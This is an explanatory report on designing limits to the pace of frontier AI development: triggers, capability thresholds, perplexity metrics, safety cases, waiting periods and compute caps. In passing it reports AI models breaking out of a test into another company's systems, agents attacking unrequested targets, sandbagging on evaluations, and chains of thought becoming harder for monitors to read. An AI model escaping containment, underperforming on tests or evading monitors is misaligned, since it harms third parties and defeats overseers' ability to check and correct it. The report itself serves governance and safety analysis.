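# Designing a Restriction on AI Development: Who Triggers It, How Much Error It Tolerates, How Compliance Is Checked and How It Ends

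## What a pacing intervention is and the decisions it has to make

A pacing intervention is a deliberate, reversible limit on how fast companies develop frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The limit can be a pause, which temporarily stops one defined activity, such as training models above a given size. It can also slow development without stopping any activity.

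Advocates of pacing define it differently. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a stated level of capability come into being in a given jurisdiction. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He means that companies take adequate time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, while outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. An intervention that doesn't change when these AIs arrive fails by the first definition, but it might succeed by the second if the safety work fits within the original schedule.

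A pacing intervention differs from a permanent ban because it has an exit condition, a test that someone must pass before the limit loosens or ends. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). But a pacing intervention also works like a ban if nobody knows how to pass its test.

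Another kind of intervention holds back a finished model. The US government did this twice in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). But a limit on release alone leaves the company free to use the finished model to develop the next one, so it could last for months without doing much to slow frontier development. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

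Ordinary product regulation sets conditions and lets a company go as fast as it can meet them. Several US states require AI companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, a duty that Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports but calls insufficient. Two of these state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply their provisions only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to the legal site Lawfare. A company that publishes everything on time has met a disclosure duty even if it develops AI twice as fast as before. Regulation becomes pacing when an authority can refuse or postpone a training run.

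### How companies build a frontier model, and where a limit can act

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. This takes thousands of specialized chips weeks or months. Engineers call the processing power used compute, and measure it in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or proving a theorem, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. The company then uses the model internally, often well before releasing it.

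Internal use feeds back into development. A model that writes code and runs experiments for its developer is doing automated AI research, the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems. When each system helps build a more capable successor, the process is recursive self-improvement, which people in the field call full when no human takes part. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that partial recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

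A limit can act at any of these stages, or before the first one, by restricting chips. US controls on chip exports to China already do this, and they show how hard it is to keep developers from getting around such a limit. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16 against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers instead of buying them.

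Limits on training runs cap their size or delay their start. The two main limits on research are waiting periods and research compute caps. A waiting period bars the developer from using a new model to improve later ones for a fixed time after training. A research compute cap restricts how much compute a developer may use for AI research, as opposed to serving customers. A limit on internal use goes further than either by keeping the company's own staff from running the model, or from running it with certain tools. Limits on release do not restrict any of these earlier stages.

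Limits that apply at an early stage, before a model exists, have to rest on guesses because nobody can test the model yet. Limits that apply later rest on better evidence, but by then the model is on the company's servers, where someone could steal it or it could do damage itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the models that broke out was an unreleased research system, so no release rule would have covered it.

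### Five decisions

Whichever stage a limit acts on, someone has to make five decisions over its life. The first concerns detection, and it settles who watches for signs of danger and what access they have. One candidate is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who has nearly the same ongoing access to an AI company as an employee.

Then someone has to declare that the trigger, the event or finding that brings the restriction into force, has occurred. The trigger is often a capability threshold, a level of measured ability that the rule names in advance and at which a stated duty or restriction begins. Whoever makes the decision can raise a false alarm, imposing the restriction when the danger is absent, or miss a real danger and leave it unrestricted. If the tests and evaluators stay the same, requiring stronger evidence reduces false alarms but increases misses.

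Once the limit applies, the question is whether the company obeys it. Verification means that someone other than the restricted party checks.

Lifting the restriction is a separate decision, and it need not be made in the same way as the decision to impose it. The developer may have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The authorities may also prefer a staged exit, which lifts the restriction in steps that each have their own test and can be reversed. One reason to use steps is overhang, the buildup of unused chips, data and methods during the restriction, which could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends.

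The remaining decision is who bears the burden of the restriction. A company that stops training loses ground to rivals, its customers wait longer for better tools, and its investors pay for idle chips. This decision matters from the start, because anyone who expects to bear the burden has a reason to look less hard for the danger.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an early scheme for developers, addresses many of the same decisions in five steps. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the finding and pause related work too. Precautions are then put in place, and work resumes only once the developers reach certain safety thresholds. These steps cover detection, trigger and exit, but they don't include an outside check on the pausing companies or a division of the costs. In the first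 of the four versions the paper discusses, pausing is wholly voluntary and depends on public pressure.

The decisions have to be designed together, as an invented case shows. Suppose a law requires any developer whose model completes at least 60 percent of a standard set of AI research tasks to stop training larger models until a regulator accepts a safety case. In March a company named Alder tests its model with a crude set-up and gets 48 percent. With better tools the same model would have reached 66. The regulator has no grounds to act, and Alder spends six months using the model to design a successor. In September its rival Birch tests carefully, reports 61 percent and has to stop. Inspectors check Birch's data centers and correctly find everything in order, but their checks don't address the risk from Alder's model. In December the regulator accepts Birch's safety case and lifts the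 limit, unaware that Alder has the more dangerous model. Because Birch has lost customers to Alder in the meantime, it also uses a crude set-up the next time it runs the test.

Because of one bad measurement, the order went to the wrong company, the inspectors were sent to the wrong buildings, and the exit test was meaningless. The cost rule then did the most lasting harm, because the honest company learned from it to measure badly. Sending more inspectors to Birch would not have fixed any of these problems.

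### How the question became urgent

An earlier call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The leading laboratories went on training. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models by studying the weak ones of 2023. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks safety researchers can learn a lot from current models, so an extra year or two would be worth having.

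"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of the AI companies, changed the standing of the subject when it appeared on July 28, 2026. The full text, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, asks only that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories do not ask any company to slow down now, and they name no date or capability level at which one should. They argue that society may need the option of more time, that competition keeps each company and country from slowing alone, and that the tools for slowing together do not exist. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause".

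The first count of signatories was 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, and Willison (2026) later gave 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, and according to Axios, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

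A tally that thezvi quotes, which uses headcounts from LinkedIn, puts the letter's signatories at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. A little under half of all signatories came from Anthropic. The letter is good evidence of what many senior researchers think but much weaker evidence about the workforce as a whole, though employees who did not sign may never have seen it.

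On September 12, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down, and no longer just for preparing to. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and that a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies host embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting evaluators.

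The two governments that matter most for the third step responded within days. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), and called the worries about AI a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. In Beijing, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". The essay also urged the United States to keep advanced chips out of China, and Guo's reported remarks do not separate his rejection of that proposal from his rejection of pacing. Senior Chinese advisers have since been more direct. "Development is paramount," Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

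### Where things stand in early December 2026

No US federal law limits how fast a company may develop a frontier model. The only limits on American developers' pace are those they set themselves, and most of the detail about those limits concerns Anthropic.

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposed five principles for a law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic has already moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), from the Greek trade outlet InfoCom,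 adds that Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause.

Two further limits at Anthropic are less certain. One is a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model may help with research on its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) and Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) treat it as already in effect, while InfoCom calls it a planned trial. The other is a hold on the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. That claim comes from Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts others' commentary, and needs better confirmation.

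The January delay is weak when measured against the five decisions. Anthropic saw the need, imposed the limit, bears the burden and will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress to start. It has begun to work with embedded evaluators, which puts outsiders close to the process, but they have no reported power to make the company keep its commitment.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1 with internet access barred during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The remaining restriction governs how OpenAI trains but doesn't limit how fast. On November 22 Pachocki proposed common limits that no developer would cross until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding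 and monitoring AI behavior. Altman backed him, but Pachocki named neither a level nor a starting date, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, so developers have no specific limit to follow yet. Google has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, by Freedom Bunker's count.

The White House accord that Trump signed with six technology executives in September is voluntary too. It mainly concerns internal and external auditors who assess safety, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Several bills and drafts are circulating, but their sponsors have not agreed on the core ideas, and Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. One draft, a reworked FRONTIER Act, would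 add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, Lau and colleagues write. Those requirements would make recursive self-improvement more visible but would not slow it.

Export controls are the only legal limit in force on the inputs to frontier development, and they apply to Chinese buyers of American chips. They aim to preserve an American lead rather than to slow the frontier as a whole, and they have had large exceptions. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese customers, though none had shipped by then. The American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for reporting AI incidents after their September summit. Neither commits anyone to a slower pace, and Free Press Journal describes their status as unclear. American and Chinese officials might have taken the matter up at the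 Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, but they do not appear to have met about it.

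## Limits that apply when a capability threshold is crossed

Under a conditional limit, a company develops its models at full speed until one of them crosses a capability threshold. It then stops or slows development until it has put specified safeguards in place. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will stop training that model until it can protect the weights from theft.

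People who disagree about the danger can still agree to stop if models cross a capability threshold. Someone who thinks models will never cross it gives up nothing by agreeing, and someone who expects them to cross it next year gets a stop when it matters. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023 lacked this advantage because it would have started regardless of what tests of the models showed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that a full halt risks a later restart from a worse position. He prefers a pace that can rise while security and resilience keep up and fall when they don't.

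Such rules may also be worth adopting before anyone knows how to write them well. Regulators who act early may write bad rules, but the research needed to write good ones could take decades. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, proposes treating "if-then commitments" the way software companies treat a first product, by releasing a rough version, seeing what goes wrong and revising it. He was writing mainly about companies' voluntary commitments, which companies can also weaken when they revise them. The argument applies less easily to statutes, because legislatures rarely revise them every few months.

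The bargain works only if someone can measure the threshold before the harm occurs and someone knows how to build the safeguards.

### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI described an early version of the design in *Coordinated Pausing* (September 2023). Their version has five steps: testing, individual pauses, joint pauses, investigation and resumption.

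The scheme starts with testing frontier models for abilities such as manipulating people, finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons. Developers, outside organizations or both can run the tests. Alaga and Schuett knew of no tests for some of these abilities, including weapons development.

When a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models, and doesn't deploy any of them. The developer also restricts access to similar models that customers already use, which is possible only if it hasn't published their weights, because it can't recall downloaded files. It stops publishing related research too. Alaga and Schuett lean toward also stopping the research itself, but are less sure about that.

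They do not define when two models are "similar", though they mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria. A narrow definition would let a developer resume almost immediately after a small change to the architecture, while a broad one would let a single failed test stop most of the industry. They also leave the danger threshold open. They argue that it should be high because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models pass.

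Next, the other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work. Without this step, a company that tests honestly loses its lead to companies that don't. Developers can learn of the failure directly from the company, from a public announcement or from an auditor that several companies share. Using a shared auditor also reduces the legal risk, because rivals who agree among themselves to hold back products may violate antitrust law.

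During the pause, the developer isolates the model, protects it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer, for instance by retraining it. Work resumes once the model meets set safety thresholds.

*Coordinated Pausing* offers four ways to put this into force:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public.
- Developers sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions.
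- One auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom have agreed to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

A shared auditor would have helped in the hypothetical case of Alder and Birch, because it would probably have used the same tools to test both models. But a shared auditor covers only the companies that sign up. A law could cover all of them, but it would have to specify a threshold, which Alaga and Schuett could not supply.

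In one survey, 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". "Sufficiently" is hard to define, and two experts could agree with the statement while picturing thresholds that would be crossed years apart.

### What developers promise now

Twelve companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Any promise a company makes about pausing usually appears in its framework.

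OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" when it could open new ones. At High, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, so only this threshold can interrupt training. As of April 2025, OpenAI applied the thresholds to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, was still a research topic without a threshold, even though it could make a model appear to be below the thresholds in all three areas.

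OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch, lists the conditions, which OpenAI itself would assess. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

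A clause that lets a company lower its standards when a rival has already released a dangerous capability has some justification, because withholding a second copy may protect few people. But if two companies both have such a clause, each may lower its standards without breaking its commitments as soon as one falls short, or the other believes it has.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The commitment therefore no longer applies in a close race, when a company has the strongest reason to skimp on safeguards.

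Anthropic still has a much looser promise, which Amodei made in November when he wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. The trigger is a change of mind among the company's leaders, which no outsider can test for. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic also told investors in its stock-market prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

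In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve of the industry's safety frameworks in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They backed each of the 780 scores with reasoning and quotations from the framework. Their ideal framework uses pairs of thresholds. When a model reaches a stated level of risk, the company must show a stated level of protection, and if it can't, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

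Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8, with a median of 18. The scores also cover areas such as internal audit and transparency, so they do not measure pause commitments alone. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing pauses, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. No company scored as much as 25 percent for defining how much risk it will accept, and without that definition no one can show that a company has exceeded its limit.

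A low score against the standards of nuclear power is unsurprising in an industry this young. A company may also behave better or worse than its framework, and Anthropic's 34 percent is for the policy it had before February 2026. The finding about wording is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on how anyone weights the criteria. If a framework says only that a company "may consider pausing", an outsider cannot tell afterward whether the company kept its promise.

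The law may even encourage vague pledges. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that makes a firm pledge to pause therefore takes on a legal risk it could avoid with a vague one.

### Perplexity as the threshold

All of these frameworks depend on tests for particular abilities, so they can't warn of an ability until someone has built a test for it. Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026) tries to avoid this problem. It argues for comparing developers by how well their models predict data, and for basing shared safety standards on that comparison.

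A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, testers take text it has not seen and note the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity itself is e raised to that number. Engineers also call log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss.

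If a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the natural logarithms of those probabilities add up to about −4.6, so the log-perplexity is 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A better model that gives the last token 0.4 instead of 0.1 has a lower log-perplexity of 0.80 and a lower perplexity of 2.2.

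OpenAI measured its models on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models that scored below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that the company had been giving its models for more than a year. Pachocki expects further capabilities of this kind between 0.68 and 0.7.

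Pachocki has two complaints about task benchmarks. The first is that he believes models had largely saturated the older ones by the time of GPT-4, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so it makes little sense to compare old and new models on the same test. The second is that benchmarks cover only abilities that somebody thought to test. Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know what will appear near 0.7 and may not be testing for it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Perplexity keeps falling as models improve, whatever abilities they gain, and testers can measure it whether humans or AI systems made the improvement. He thinks AI could set off an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

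But the same uncertainty makes it hard to pick a number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development whom thezvi quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A falling score is therefore a sign that new capabilities may be coming, but not of which ones. That can justify a ceiling with a wide margin below the current frontier score, but it isn't enough to establish whether 0.72 is safe and 0.70 is not. Pachocki has not yet named a limit.

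He is a little more definite about what would lift it. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. These monitors look for signs of bad intent in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI would then like to see further limits, each with its own milestone.

Research that Pachocki helped supervise supports the choice of milestone. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would work, but they suggest that the monitors companies use today will get worse as models improve. Perplexity therefore tracks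 part of the danger as well as general ability. But before "a successor" can serve as a test, somebody would have to decide what counts as a successor and how many concealed plans it must catch.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in perplexity as a metric, and Mint's *Explained* reproduces the list. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses advances outside pretraining, above all chain-of-thought reasoning. And because no one can predict text perfectly, perplexity has an unknown minimum, and small improvements in the score near that minimum will mean large gains in ability. Limits spaced at equal intervals of perplexity would therefore permit larger and larger jumps in ability.

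Of these problems, comparison across companies looks the easiest to fix. Microsoft has reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, according to thezvi. But Microsoft had access to those data and uses the same tokens as OpenAI, which most companies don't. A company that uses different tokens could report its loss per byte of text instead, and the industry would need a common test set that no one had trained on.

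A much more serious flaw in Pachocki's proposed metric is that it barely registers the advance made by reasoning models. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when OpenAI's first results with these models convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people.

Anthropic's chief science officer answered him on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Loss is a good research tool, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes, but it leaves out reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* relays the figures with which he makes the point. He set the loss of OpenAI's models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

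| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

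In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a perplexity limit would slow progress, using data from 19 open-weight reasoning models. He fitted a line that predicts a model's capability index from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall, so about half of the progress would have continued under a cap. His range for that share is 35 to 75 percent, and he doubts that the result transfers neatly to the leading closed models.

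Those 19 models were developed when no cap was in place. Under a cap, companies would move money and researchers from pretraining into reinforcement learning, so progress in that area would probably speed up. Ivanov therefore treats halving the speed of progress as the most a cap could achieve. Kaplan's reply, as reported by IT之家, raises the safety concern that badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can directly teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. A cap on pretraining alone could therefore push companies toward the riskier kind of training.

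Companies could also cheat by making a strong model look weak. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. That trick would be obvious, but a developer could find subtler ones.

These objections don't rule out Pachocki's proposal, which was to base limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan also wants several measures: capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, embedded evaluators, and waiting periods. They disagree about how much the limits should depend on perplexity. Kaplan's position is stronger for the years of the reasoning models, but perplexity may have become more informative since. thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining hardly advanced between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and has improved quickly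 from GPT-5.3 on. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artifact of measurement, since newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov's results on other kinds of text suggest that this effect is small.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over the crudest alternative, a limit on training compute, because more efficient pretraining lowers the loss, and therefore perplexity. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Kaplan's figures in IT之家, so a compute limit at that level would have missed them.

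### Safety cases and the power to block

A perplexity limit stops every developer at the same value. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a more flexible rule that would require developers to present a safety case before continuing a frontier training run.

Stelling and colleagues explain that safety cases for frontier models usually rest on one of three arguments: the model is unable to do serious harm, controls would stop it if it tried, or it is unlikely to try. The first argument gets harder to make with every generation of models. The third requires knowing what a model is disposed to do, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. That leaves the second argument, control, which depends heavily on monitoring. An OpenAI study calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, but also predicts that chains of thought will become harder to monitor.

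As models improve and monitors fall behind, developers will fail to make a safety case more often, provided reviewers hold to a fixed standard. Training will then slow without anyone having to set a numerical limit. If reviewers relax the standard, the requirement will become a formality. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how outsiders should look for flaws in a safety case before anyone relies on it, which would help keep the standard from slipping.

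Under Amodei's principle for pacing, the government would have final authority to stop a company from training or deploying a model that crosses a set level of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". According to the passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), this power covers a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. Officials would have to follow a defined administrative process, so that they could not block a model secretly or on a whim.

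The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, opposes case-by-case blocking as the main way to slow development (*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*) and would rather limit how much compute companies spend on AI research. In his reply to Amodei, Lifland gives two reasons to doubt that case-by-case blocking would be enough. He thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. He also thinks that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown.

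Together these points make a strong objection. If for years to come no one can honestly show that a superintelligent model is safe, the limit holds only if officials keep refusing approval, on disputed evidence, while a company with billions of dollars at stake tells them its model is fine. A cap on research compute applies even if officials lose that argument.

The best reply is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Poor science makes it as hard to show that a model is safe as to show that it is dangerous. If the developer must show that a model is safe before training continues, weak risk assessment slows development instead of speeding it up. A compute cap also requires judgment, since someone has to set its level and decide when to raise it. Lifland himself supports giving the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their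 own work.

This reply fits OpenAI's proposal better than Amodei's. In the wording that Lifland quotes, the government may block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", which seems to leave officials to establish the risk. Legislators could fix this by requiring the developer to show that the risk is acceptable, but they would then have to enforce that requirement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that competent engineering and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, which is the premise that makes the rule bearable for companies. If he is right, an honest reviewer would keep refusing approval, and the conditional limit would become a halt of unknown length.

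## Standing limits: waiting periods and caps on research compute

Standing limits bind every frontier developer from the day they take effect, whether or not anyone has found a dangerous model. Waiting periods and caps on research compute can work this way.

The best argument for keeping such limits always in force is that a finding of danger may come too late. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on a months-long investigation inside Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and judged that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's team had not expected this, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic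 acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If so, a limit triggered by that finding would have taken effect only after the acceleration was well under way, and only because Anthropic had let METR investigate. However, the evidence comes from one company, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Standing limits also avoid most of the disputes over evidence that come with case-by-case approval, because officials enforce them by counting days or chip-hours. The AI Futures Project adds that a compute limit treats all frontier companies alike, so a government can't easily use it to punish a company it dislikes. Case-by-case approval makes such targeting easier.

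The drawback of standing limits is that they slow development even when there is no danger. IFP, a Washington think tank, thinks the evidence supports the view that AI research is moving rapidly toward full automation, but that people understand much less about how far this will accelerate capabilities and what risks it might pose. A waiting period partly addresses this uncertainty, because keeping new models out of research for two months has little effect if they hardly speed it up. A compute cap cuts research by the same amount regardless of how much AI speeds it up.

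### Waiting periods

In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. He treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum that runs from what companies have done for years, such as using models to write data-filtering code and speed up calculations on their chips, to full recursive self-improvement. He wants to use the waiting period to draw a line somewhere in between.

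In outline, the rule would have a company compare each newly trained model with those it already has. If the new one had "significantly greater capabilities", a waiting period would begin, during which the company's researchers would have to keep using their older models. They could not have the new model write training code, design experiments or produce training data for its successors. They could still test it and use it for safety research, because the wording bars only work that makes future frontier models more capable. Nothing in the passage stops the company from selling the model in the meantime.

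The public might therefore get a model before the company's own AI researchers do. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage because it gives society time to respond. But some customers do AI research too. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes lags that apply only to the developer from "uniform" lags that also apply to outside users. Without a uniform lag, a rival could use the new model for its own research while the developer waits.

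Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waiting period applies to each model that advances the frontier. Amodei describes the commitment, reproduced in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), as an experiment and a small first step. The AI Futures Project's August proposal went much further and would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to assist AI research.

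A hypothetical example shows how a waiting period affects the loop in which AI improves AI. Suppose a company needs 180 days of research to build its next model, and each new model makes research 50% faster. Without a waiting period, the second model takes 120 days, the third 80 and the fourth 53.

With a 60-day waiting period, the company has to work on the second model at the old speed for the first 60 days, completing 60 of the 180 days' worth of work. It does the remaining 120 at the higher speed in 80 days, so the whole cycle takes 140 days.

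| Model under development | No limit | 60-day waiting period | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 days | 180 days | none |
| Second | 120 days | 140 days | 17% |
| Third | 80 days | 100 days | 25% |
| Fourth | 53 days | 73 days | 38% |

The company has sat through three waiting periods, 180 days in all, but the fourth model arrives only 60 days late. As long as a cycle lasts longer than the waiting period, the delay per cycle is:

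delay = length of the waiting period × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

The more a new model speeds up research, the longer the company is delayed by setting it aside, from no delay if there is no speedup to nearly the full 60 days if the speedup is enormous.

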